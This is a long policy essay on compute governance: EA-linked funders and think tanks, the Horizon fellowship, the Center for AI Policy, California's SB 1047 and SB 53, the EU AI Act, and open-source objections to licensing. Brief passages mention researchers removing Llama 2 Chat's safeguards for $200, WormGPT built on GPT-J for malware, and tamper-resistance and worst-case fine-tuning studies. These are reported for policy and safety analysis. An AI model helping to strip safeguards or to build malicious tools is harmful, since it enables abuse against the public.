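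In the third post, published on 14 October 2021, Heim argued for governing compute. He repeated an argument by Anderljung and a co-author that compute is easier to govern than talent, ideas or data. He added that people working on AI governance seemed to agree more about compute than about anything else. He described their shared goal as "restricting and regulating access to compute resources for less cautious actors", though they had not settled on a particular policy. He based this on early research and conversations, so it is weak evidence of what the whole field thought. It does show that some advocates had restriction in mind from the beginning, and not only the reporting duties that later became law.

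Heim also thought it somewhat likely that governments would tighten export controls on AI hardware, and that they might legally classify it as a weapon within a few decades. The tighter controls came a year later. Few people seem to have noticed the post at the time, as it has only three comments and 21 points, the forum's measure of readers' approval.

Research groups soon hired people to work on these questions. Heim and Anderljung were at GovAI by early 2023. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that grew out of the EA movement, advertised for a compute governance researcher. Its AI governance team became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank. By December the forecasting site Metaculus was running a tournament on Chinese AI chips to support IAPS's research.

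Heim had complained that researchers lacked data on how much compute AI models used, and he shared a dataset that he and others were building. Epoch AI, which Jaime Sevilla and several colleagues started in 2022, focused on this kind of data. Heim, Sevilla and others wrote an early study of how training compute had grown. Both supporters and opponents of compute controls now use Epoch AI's estimates.

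CSET, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) brought the idea of controlling computing power to people who worried more about China than about superintelligence. Their researchers could recommend chip controls without holding any view on human extinction. All three study national security, and none is an EA organisation, but all have received money from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, became president of RAND in 2022, and Heim later worked there.

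### The donors

Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving recommends grants and Good Ventures usually pays them, so the same grant can appear under either name.

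The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest posted on the EA Forum in 2026, estimates what the main donors give to AI safety:

| Donor | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |

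Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money may appear twice because donors give through one another. The table covers every kind of AI safety work, much of it technical research unrelated to controlling chips. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, is not an EA organisation.

Individual grants give a better idea of what the policy work cost. CSET started in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, and RAND received more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy also lists a grant of $2,537,600 to GovAI for "AI field building", which means bringing more people into the subject. These institutions also work on many other subjects, so the sums are upper limits on what they contributed to research on compute.

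Coefficient Giving later invited proposals for AI governance projects, typically offering $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, according to *Request for Proposals* on the EA movement's website. The call closed on 25 January 2026. In a notice reproduced on Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* page, the grantmaker said it expected its giving to AI governance to keep growing, but its staff would spend more time looking for gaps themselves. This approach gives a donor more say over which organisations exist and makes it harder for outsiders with unfashionable ideas to be heard.

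Smaller funds take more of their ideas from applicants. From 2017, the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants averaging about $42,000, for a total of just under $35 million. In 2026 EA Funds, the movement's own grantmaking body, announced that it was replacing this fund with a Transformative AI Fund. The new fund starts with about $1 million and will usually make grants of less than $150,000. The old fund's grants totalled less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025 alone.

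The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. His stated priorities are unusually favourable to strict controls, and include certifying data centres, setting speed limits for AI, building controls into hardware and ensuring that the systems can be switched off. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, so he has a financial interest in one of the companies that such controls would restrict.

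### Courses and fellowships

80,000 Hours, which grew out of the EA movement and advises people on how to do good with their careers, published a long podcast interview with Heim about compute governance in June 2023. BlueDot Impact, founded in 2022, runs courses on AI safety, and at least one student has written a final project on controlling compute. It began giving grants in 2026 and planned to award about $4 million that year.

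People who want to do this work for a living often apply next for a fellowship. GovAI advertised its 2023 summer fellowship on the EA Forum. IAPS also runs a fellowship, and its *2026 AI Policy Fellows* gives biographies of 28 people. Only three list chips or compute controls among their main interests: Severin Field (the geopolitics of compute and export controls), Maximus Rafla (compute governance and hardware-enabled verification) and Ethan Chiu (semiconductor supply chains). The other fellows include a Marine Corps pilot, a British diplomat and a German local politician. None of the biographies mentions effective altruism, although some list earlier AI safety programmes.

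### The Horizon Institute

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays people with expertise in AI, biotechnology and similar fields to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, got the idea while hiring for CSET in 2019. People who understood AI usually had no policy experience and were risky to hire, and few programmes existed to train them. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said that he had never run a non-profit and had no legal entity to receive donations, so Open Philanthropy agreed to house the project at first.

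Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* records $2,869,940 in seed money in January 2022 for the first group of fellows, some of their hosts and other programme costs. That is about $190,000 for each of the 15 fellows. Five went to government offices: the Pentagon's policy office, the federal cybersecurity agency, the health department, a Senate subcommittee and the office of Senator Martin Heinrich. The other ten went to think tanks and non-profits, including CSET and the Brookings Institution.

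Horizon then became independent and spent $2.66 million in its first year. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 2022 to 2024, including $11,837,990 from Good Ventures in 2023. Another $17.7 million came through intermediaries such as the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which do not have to name the donors whose money they pass on. Donors with obvious EA connections therefore supplied at least 40 per cent of the total, and the true share could be much higher.

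By January 2026 the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows full-time and was training another 35, its largest group so far, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). A separate programme offers career grants of up to $100,000 to people trying to move into AI policy. Most Horizon fellows earned a base salary of $105,000 in 2023. Those starting in 2027 will get $130,000, and a new class of senior fellows at least $190,000, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which also reports that over 90 per cent of former fellows have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government.

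Past fellows have worked at the Commerce Department, which runs the chip export controls, and for the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. They may not have worked on chips there. Many fellows specialise in biotechnology, and one member of the first group helped run the government's free Covid test programme.

Horizon describes itself as a non-profit that supports public servants with expertise in emerging technologies. Zwetsloot says it takes no positions on policy, lets fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. The fellowship's design partly supports his account, because a fellow in a senator's office takes instructions from the senator. But Horizon chooses the fellows, and its largest known donor supported the original programme as part of the donor's work on risks from AI and pandemics.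 A donor can influence policy by helping to choose who advises officials, without telling anyone what to say. To find out whether this happened, someone would have to compare the fellows' advice with what their hosts would otherwise have heard.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service advertised its 2026 fellowship on the EA Forum, and effective altruism's own website listed the fellowship under global catastrophic risks in *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommends donating to Horizon. It interviewed fellows and people who work with them, and argues in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that better expertise in government protects against too much regulation as well as too little. When Horizon had placed about 50 people, Founders Pledge conceded that it was too early to judge the effect on their careers.

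### Britain's Future of Compute Review

In 2022, ministers asked an independent panel what computing power the country would need, which gave British researchers a chance to put the case for compute governance directly to a government. The panel invited evidence, and both GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank concerned with extreme risks, submitted some.

CLTR's submission, *Future of compute review*, came from people who described themselves as experts in AI governance from universities, industry and government. It recommended more computing power for university researchers, who had far less than AI companies and so struggled to examine those companies' models. It also recommended that the government monitor and govern the use of compute, with closer oversight for larger amounts.

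In its March 2023 report, the panel recommended a public AI Research Resource to give academics more computing power, an idea several of the advocates had supported. The panel also acknowledged that AI applications needing a lot of compute posed new risks, but it discussed these risks in only a short paragraph and recommended nothing to reduce them.

Five researchers published a reply calling this a missed opportunity: Jess Whittlestone of CLTR, Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Heim and Anderljung of GovAI, and Girish Sastry of OpenAI. All but Whittlestone later co-wrote the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues. In the reply, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, in *Response to the UK’s Future of Compute Review*, asked the government to explore four ideas:

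- Researchers who wanted larger amounts of public compute would have to show that they would use it responsibly, or submit their systems to outside review.
- Companies would report training runs above a very high threshold, and might later need a licence for them. A voluntary pilot could come first.
- Compute providers would check the identity of customers who used very large amounts for AI.
- Academics would get access to leading companies' finished models as well as to chips.

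According to the reply, these measures would affect only a handful of customers and leave nearly all other uses of compute alone. It also quoted Sam Altman, who had just written that governments should have "insight about training runs above a certain scale". Altman's support showed that a leading developer was willing to accept some reporting, but it was not independent evidence for the reply's case, because one of the five authors worked at the company he ran.

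The government took up the proposals for more computing power. In its budget that month, it promised about £900 million for a new supercomputer and the AI Research Resource. It did not require companies to report training runs or cloud providers to check their customers. In June 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed to give the government early access to their models for safety research. This resembled the fourth idea, except that the access went to officials instead of universities.

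Universities and the computer industry also wanted the £900 million, so the advocates should not be credited with it. The advocates made two requests that would have put duties on companies, and neither was granted.

### The Center for AI Policy

In the United States, some people in the movement thought papers and submissions were too slow and wanted to lobby Congress openly. Four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center for AI Policy in Washington in June 2023. Jason Green-Lowe, who became its executive director, had been an effective altruist for about 15 years. He said its mission was to "directly and openly urge the US Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation".

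The center wrote a model bill that included a licensing plan for the most advanced AI systems. The bill would have set security standards for the largest data centres and required them to identify their customers. Wholesalers would have had to report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter, far fewer than a frontier model needs. Green-Lowe wanted officials to know who was accumulating chips, partly so that the government could halt AI development if it decided to, but he said the center was not asking for a pause.

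By May 2025 its staff had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, and Green-Lowe reported that three offices had accepted its changes to their bills. None of the three bills passed. His account was written to ask for donations. It did not name the offices, because doing so would have broken Washington's conventions, so readers had to take much of it on trust.

In 2024, according to Green-Lowe, several donors wrote the Center for AI Policy cheques for at least $100,000 after a half-hour video call. In 2025 the center's funding fell by more than half. In May it had about $150,000 left, and it needed at least $133,000 a month for a staff of ten. Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic and the Long-Term Future Fund had all turned it down. So had MIRI, although MIRI wanted much stricter controls than the center did. The center soon announced in its newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, that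 it was winding down.

Green-Lowe said the donors gave him no specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from others that the center was not worth funding. He thought the donors were wrong. But the center had problems. Most of the original volunteers left soon after it hired its first professionals, and for a time Green-Lowe was its director, legislative drafter and fundraiser at once. A reader who worked in government relations suggested another explanation, that press coverage linking AI safety groups to their donors had made political work riskier for those donors. The reader did not know whether this had affected any particular decision.

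### Bills and elections

Other groups had more success with legislatures. In California, outside organisations can formally sponsor a bill, which means they help write and promote it. The sponsors of SB 1047 included Encode, which began as a youth movement, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Encode then sponsored SB 53 with the Secure AI Project, which also worked with the New York legislators behind the RAISE Act. A third sponsor of both California bills, Economic Security California Action, campaigns mainly on incomes and corporate power and has no roots in the EA movement.

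In Washington, the Center for AI Safety's political arm has promoted location checks for chips. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which backed the GAIN AI Act, has received money on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Encode has received grants from Tallinn's fund and from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development.

These groups were small compared with the industry's political operation. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign organisation with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured lighter regulation. In November two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, announced a rival network, Public First. Carson also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation.

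In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm, enough to cover the Center for AI Policy's minimum budget for more than twelve years. It was the largest known gift to the campaign for AI safety rules in the 2026 elections. Because it came from an AI developer, the campaign is hard to describe simply as a project of EA philanthropists.

### Who is an effective altruist

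The people and groups in this coalition have very different relationships with the movement, and a grant from an EA donor does not make its recipient an effective altruist:

| Organisation | Relationship with EA | How it describes its work |
|---|---|---|
| EA Funds | Part of the movement | Funding new projects to help the arrival of powerful AI go well |
| 80,000 Hours | Grew out of the movement | Helping people find careers that do more good |
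| Coefficient Giving | Largest associated donor | Reducing catastrophic risks from AI, among about a dozen causes |
| Center for AI Policy | Led by an effective altruist | Persuading Congress to pass strong AI safety laws |
| GovAI | Received EA grants; some staff active in the movement | Helping humanity manage the transition to advanced AI |
| Epoch AI | Received EA grants | Research on trends in AI |
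| Horizon Institute | Began inside Open Philanthropy | Helping technology experts enter public service |
| CSET, RAND, CNAS | Received EA grants | Independent research on security and public policy |

Some allies reject the label "effective altruist". Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it rather outdated. Anthropic still has many connections with the movement, including Amodei's marriage to Karnofsky, who now works there. Other allies, such as Senators Banks and Warren, want to keep advanced chips from China for stated reasons that don't depend on effective altruism.

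### Insiders and pause campaigners

People who accept that AI could kill everyone disagree about how to prevent it. Some take jobs in AI companies, government and established think tanks, hoping to influence decisions from the inside. Open Philanthropy took this approach in 2017 when it committed $30 million to OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined the company's board. Others think that working with the companies helps them build the systems both groups fear, and campaign publicly to make them stop.

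The second approach drew wide attention in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The developers did not pause. PauseAI, a protest group, started two months after the letter, and its American branch now lobbies members of Congress for a treaty. MIRI, which had spent most of its history on technical research, began arguing for the halt that its draft treaty proposes.

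Donors long preferred the insiders, and some of their reasons are good. A clumsy campaign can turn AI safety into a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that Congress never repeals, while a weak research project usually wastes only its funding. American tax law also discourages gifts for lobbying. Donations to organisations like the Center for AI Policy are not tax-deductible, and private foundations cannot earmark grants for lobbying. Officials may also be more willing to meet someone who wants a reporting rule than someone who wants to shut down an industry.

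The preference for research also had drawbacks. Green-Lowe argued that when Congress became alarmed about AI in spring 2023, the safety movement had neither a concrete bill to offer nor a political network to support one. He estimated that AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate. The estimate suited him because he was raising money for advocacy, but another policy paper seems of little use if nobody brings it to a legislator. One reader of his appeal complained that lobbyists for AI safety keep quiet about what they want so that they can "get in the right rooms", and then find that nobody listens when they do say it.

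Another reader suspected that donors who had investments in AI companies, or whose friends did, avoided groups that might slow those companies down. The reader was not confident that this explained the center's troubles, and pointed out that Tallinn had funded it despite his stake in Anthropic. The center's closure is poor evidence for the theory because the center never asked for a pause, and MIRI, which does not like AI companies, also turned it down.

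By September 2026 some of the insiders were openly discussing how to slow AI down. On 7 September, five days before Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Peter Wildeford of IAPS published a post on the EA Forum about preparing to "pace the frontier". Another post, on 15 September, proposed that AI companies practise slowing down in public exercises. PauseAI and MIRI do not trust the companies to decide how fast is safe.

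## Objections from open-source developers

Many open-source developers distrust the leading AI companies as much as PauseAI and MIRI do, but conclude that as many people as possible should have powerful models. They think rules on who may train or release such models would leave the models under those companies' control.

Open-source developers object to some controls much more than others. Reporting a training run requires some paperwork, but a duty to prevent misuse is far more serious, because nobody can monitor or recall a model's weights once they are public. A duty to keep control of the model therefore amounts to a ban on publishing it.

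### The case for publishing

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of fast.ai, which offers free machine learning courses, made the broadest version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which proposed safety standards for the most capable models and ways to enforce them, possibly including licences.

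Howard argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can serve almost any purpose, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. In his view, the only way to prevent misuse is to keep the model itself from the public and offer only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. The few people with full access would then have a huge advantage over everyone else. Other groups would try to steal the weights, or spend the roughly $100 million he thought they would need to train a rival. If AI becomes as powerful as the advocates of licensing expect, Howard thinks this concentration of power could itself destroy society.

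Howard would regulate the use of AI models rather than their development. People who did harm with a model would be liable for it, and anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this and, in some cases, pass safety checks first. Governments would also secure dangerous equipment, such as DNA printers. He argues that a model only turns numbers into other numbers until someone uses it, so "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity".

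This argument is persuasive for a crime such as fraud, where the police can pursue the fraudster. It is much weaker for an engineered pandemic, because the threat of a lawsuit would not deter someone willing to start one. Howard's distinction between development and use also leaves out publication, which is neither and is the subject of most of the dispute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests regulating large AI developers as companies, instead of regulating particular models or uses. That would spare volunteers, but not a company like Meta, whose published models many volunteers build on.

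The organisations that build and host open models had more practical complaints. EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a 2023 paper that Hugging Face, GitHub and three other organisations also signed, examined the duties in the European Parliament's draft of the law. EleutherAI had published more than two dozen language models, and for nearly three years it was a group of volunteers with no legal status. The draft would have required such a group to run a quality management system, which takes a definite product and staff who know the law. The group would have had to log the resources used in training, but volunteers usually borrow a cluster, and only its owner can measure this accurately. It would also have had to keep the documents for ten years.

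The signatories concluded that rules requiring full control of the development chain create "insurmountable barriers for participants in the open AI ecosystem". GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* also warned that the law might treat open projects as commercial products.

They also argued that outsiders can inspect an open model in ways they cannot inspect a closed one. When the photo app Lensa produced sexualised pictures of women, a reporter traced the problem to particular images in LAION-5B, the public dataset behind the app's image model. EleutherAI's Pythia project released 16 models with 154 snapshots of each taken during training, which lets researchers study, for example, how models come to reproduce their training text. In October 2023 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, organised a joint statement that called openness "an antidote, not a poison".

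LAION-5B is also a good example of the harm openness can do. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) cites a Stanford investigation which found that the dataset linked to thousands of suspected images of child sexual abuse. Outsiders could discover this because the dataset was public, but by the time they did, other people had copied it and trained models on it.

### The Center for AI Policy's licensing plan

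In August 2023 the Center for AI Policy announced that it wanted the US government to license frontier AI. It told readers of the EA Forum that its aim was a "stop button for AI". Nobody can add a stop button to a model that people have already downloaded. Open-source developers also soon noticed that the plan might cover many existing models.

The Center for AI Policy counted a model as frontier AI if it met any one of several tests, including a score of 70 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, or training on more than a trillion tokens. The center said its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers, but commenters on its LessWrong announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)*, noted that nearly every recent open language model had passed a trillion tokens. Llama 2, the best open-weight model at the time, scored 68.9 per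 cent on MMLU, and dozens of modified versions already scored above 70. A search for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face returned 3,276 models. Critics imagined hobbyists having to ask the federal government for permission to modify a chatbot, while large companies just paid the fines.

Thomas Larsen, the center's director, replied that the government needed legal power over any model that might be dangerous, and that the definition did not describe which models it would actually restrict. He had deliberately set the exam threshold just above Llama 2. Meta had already published that model, so there was little point in regulating weaker ones when anyone could use Llama 2 instead.

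A threshold near the best open model would soon affect ordinary developers. As with the cap in the MIRI draft, better training methods would force the regulator to keep lowering it. One commenter calculated that if the compute needed halved every year, a run of 10^24 operations in 2033 would be as dangerous as one of 10^27 in 2023. Another expected that an agency with so many applications would either obstruct everyone or approve all of them without review.

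The center made several concessions. It dropped the token test, promised to exempt existing open models, and offered a quick exemption for clearly harmless models. It also planned to divide models into tiers and require only reporting in the lower ones. But Larsen still thought that publishing frontier models was dangerous and wanted to prevent it. The concessions helped people who modify models much more than people who publish new ones.

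The model bill that followed, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act (Center for AI Policy, *Release*, 2024), kept this difference. As Zvi Mowshowitz describes its text in *RTFB*, the bill would initially have placed no duties on developers of models trained with less than 10^24 operations. By the formula C = 6ND, the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, took about 8.4 × 10^23, so the new threshold was again just above it. Developers of larger models would have had to register their training plans, test the model every month, and stop if it reached 80 per cent on any of the listed benchmarks. Models with dangerous abilities, or close to the frontier, would have needed separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights and deployment.

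The bill would have required only a form of less than two pages for systems such as self-driving cars, weather forecasting and image generators, and it waived application fees for open-source developers. But an application for a weights permit would have scored better if the developer knew its customers' identities and gave access only to permit holders. For a deployment permit, the developer would have needed a plan to monitor the model, shut it down if necessary and stop later modifications from making it more dangerous. The fee waiver would have been little help to developers who wanted to publish a frontier model, because they could do almost none of these things. Mowshowitz, who favours strict rules for frontier AI, did not regard this as a drafting error, because he thinks nothing can make open weights safe.

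The last version of the Center for AI Policy's proposal, in 2025, exempted any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training. This would have exempted nearly everyone who had complained in 2023, but not the largest companies that publish their models.

### California's SB 1047

The same argument came up in a legislature in February 2024, when the state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill changed substantially over the next six months, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses two versions of its central definition, the "covered model". The first version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. An efficient open model could have met the second test no matter how little compute its developers had used. Legislators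 later removed that test and added a cost test, so that the bill covered a newly trained model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

Developers of covered models would have had to write a safety plan before training and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", including weapons that cause mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million in damage. They would also have needed to be able to shut the model down. An early draft arguably extended this duty to copies on other people's computers, which no publisher of weights could have shut down. Amendments limited it to copies under the developer's control.

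Modified models were harder to deal with. Under the final text, someone who fine-tuned a covered model became legally responsible for the result only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. That is about 80 per cent of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B from scratch, so hobbyists, universities and most start-ups fell below the threshold. In those cases, the original developer's duty of care extended to what other people made from its model. A company could comply by fine-tuning its own model for dangerous purposes before release to test what it could do. If the results were bad, the company would probably have had to keep the weights private.

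Howard and other opponents thought this was enough to discourage large companies from publishing, which would leave everyone else with weaker models to build on. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wrote to an Assembly committee in August 2024 about the bill's effect on open source. Neither Llama 3.1-405B nor any other open-weight model then available would have been a covered model, so the opponents, like the bill's supporters, were worried about models that did not exist yet.

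Later that month the legislature passed the bill, and on 29 September Governor Newsom vetoed it, giving two main reasons. The first was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The second was that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for important decisions. The second reason is close to Howard's argument. The first would be bad for open developers if a legislature took it seriously, because it suggests regulating small models as well.

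California's next attempt, SB 53, avoided most of the problem because it relies on disclosure and, according to the California Assembly analysis, prescribes no particular standards. Someone who publishes weights can truthfully explain how they manage catastrophic risks even if they cannot recall the model. CSIS observes that the strictest American proposals failed while more moderate ones became law.

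SB 53 is less clear than SB 1047 about modified models. The text on CounselStack counts both the original training and any later changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" towards the 10^26 threshold, with no separate minimum for the changes. A strict reading might count all of the original compute against someone who fine-tunes another company's very large open model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes leaving existing open resources out of a developer's total, which would prevent this.

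### The European exemption

The European Parliament's 2023 draft had an exemption for open-source AI but excluded foundation models, the general-purpose models that most open developers cared about. The final AI Act includes them, with conditions. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, explains which duties the exemption removes:

| Duty | Open-source model below the systemic-risk threshold | Open-source model with systemic risk |
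|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation | Exempt | Applies |
| Give information to companies building on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Applies |
| Adopt a copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Applies | Applies |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Does not arise | Applies |

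The developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and must not charge for it or otherwise make money from it. Putting it on a public site such as Hugging Face does not count as making money. Llama's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, and restrictions of this kind disqualify a model under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025. Llama 3.1-405B would fail anyway because its training compute is above the threshold for systemic risk, while DeepSeek-V3 is below it at roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

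A separate exemption covers complete AI systems, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. It does not apply to high-risk uses, prohibited uses, or systems that talk to people or generate images and text, which are the categories subject to most of the law's duties. The Commission's guidelines are more lenient toward people who modify models. They take on the developer's responsibilities only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for Llama 3.1-405B would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

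This is fairly close to what the open-source organisations had asked for. EleutherAI and the other signatories accepted basic transparency duties for all foundation models, and suggested heavier ones for models that were commercial or exceeded a threshold. Nobel and colleagues criticise the exemption for rewarding developers who publish weights and basic design information without also demanding openness about the training data. They argue that outsiders cannot properly hold a developer to account without that openness. A company can thus get credit for openness while withholding its training data, the kind of material that let the reporter explain Lensa's pictures.

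### What a publisher cannot undo

Advocates of control reply that publishing a model is one of the few decisions in AI that nobody can reverse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can respond to misuse by strengthening its safeguards, banning the customers responsible or withdrawing the model. A publisher can release a better version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it. Users can also remove the safeguards, as researchers did with Llama 2 Chat for $200. Anderljung and colleagues call the spread of dangerous models the proliferation problem. Howard dislikes the word "proliferation" because it is associated with nuclear weapons, and says that people who copy software normally call it installing or sharing.

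Testing before release solves only part of the problem, because people keep finding new ways to improve old models. Alibaba published Qwen2.5-32B in September 2024. Five months later, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) described training it further on just 1,000 worked examples of reasoning. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the new model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. A safety test at release could not have measured this ability, because it depended on a method nobody had published yet.

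Howard replies that closed models get leaked or stolen too, because weights are easy to copy and spies can bribe or blackmail the people who guard them. But a thief gives the model to one government or gang rather than to everybody, as publication does, and a company can improve its security. His better argument is that most people are not criminals, and that defenders will be stronger if they all have the best tools. That may well be right for software, where a model that finds a flaw can also help repair it, but biological defences take much longer to build.

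### How much risk open weights add

To judge a release fairly, researchers try to estimate its marginal risk, which is the extra harm people could do with the new model beyond what they could already do with search engines, closed models and older open ones. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) found that most studies of misuse had not made this comparison. They thought the added risk was clearest for fake sexual images of real people, and found too little evidence to judge many of the other dangers. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration likewise concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

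Criminals do use open models. Nobel and colleagues mention WormGPT, a tool built on EleutherAI's GPT-J for writing malware and convincing phishing emails. Their examples of benefits include a Boston hospital where Llama 3.1 did about as well as leading closed models at suggesting diagnoses for difficult cases. A hospital can run such a model without sending patients' records to an outside company.

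OpenAI ran one of the most direct tests before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, but it still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. Compared with existing open models, it added slightly to what people could do in biology and little or nothing in hacking. OpenAI had an interest in this result because it wanted to release the model, but it did try to simulate a capable attacker.

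Its comparison has a weakness that applies to every estimate of marginal risk. The existing open models were mostly Chinese, and each new release raises the baseline against which developers judge the next one. Many releases could each add very little risk while the total became large.

Filtering training data may reduce the conflict. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. This did not worsen the models' performance on unrelated tasks, and the models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of further training. EleutherAI, one of the leading defenders of open models, thus helped develop a safeguard that still works after a model's weights are published. By the formula C = 6ND, however, that much further training takes only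 about nine hours on a single H100 at 40 per cent utilisation, and a determined attacker could do far more. The models could also still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a question.

The reassuring results all concern models from 2025 or earlier. The best closed models are now much more capable, especially at hacking, and open models have tended to reach the same level later. Nobel and colleagues say open models often lag by less than six months, although the Epoch AI study they cite gives a range of 5 to 22 months. Whatever the delay, evidence that past releases did little harm is becoming a weaker guide to the effects of the next one.

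### Chinese models and American politics

In 2023 both sides were arguing mainly about Meta. By late 2026 the best open-weight models came from Chinese developers, whom no American licensing agency could stop from publishing. American politicians responded by both promoting open models and trying to limit them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish their weights. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees issued a report on American companies that use Chinese models, including Airbnb and DoorDash. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs called the trend a security risk, proposed barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and wanted the United States to build up its own open models.

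Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December and presented it as an American alternative. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent, but Ergo cost a tenth as much. A Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored higher than Ergo on two other coding tests.

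This helps the open developers' case against a purely American licence. If the United States had stopped its own companies from publishing, start-ups that wanted a cheap model they could modify would have used Chinese ones, and so would criminals. But the politicians who now support open models want American ones, and their reasons have little to do with Howard's belief in sharing. Their support could end if American companies took the lead and the US government decided that publishing weights gave technology away to China.

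For advocates of control, the Chinese models make the danger of irreversible release more pressing and American licensing less useful against it. The House chairs warned that removing Chinese models from American businesses later would take years, though those businesses obey the law. The proposed ban on using the models in federal contracts and infrastructure is the kind of rule Howard prefers, since it regulates use rather than development, but it would not stop a criminal with a downloaded copy. To prevent that copy from existing, the United States would have to use chip controls to limit what Chinese developers can train, or persuade China to agree to limits on publication.

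## Objections from smaller developers

Start-ups that keep their models' weights private worry instead about the cost and delay of complying with compute rules. A company with seven employees may have to stop other work to meet a requirement that a large legal department could handle easily. Critics therefore expect rules aimed at the largest developers to protect those developers from competition.

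### Why rules can favour incumbents

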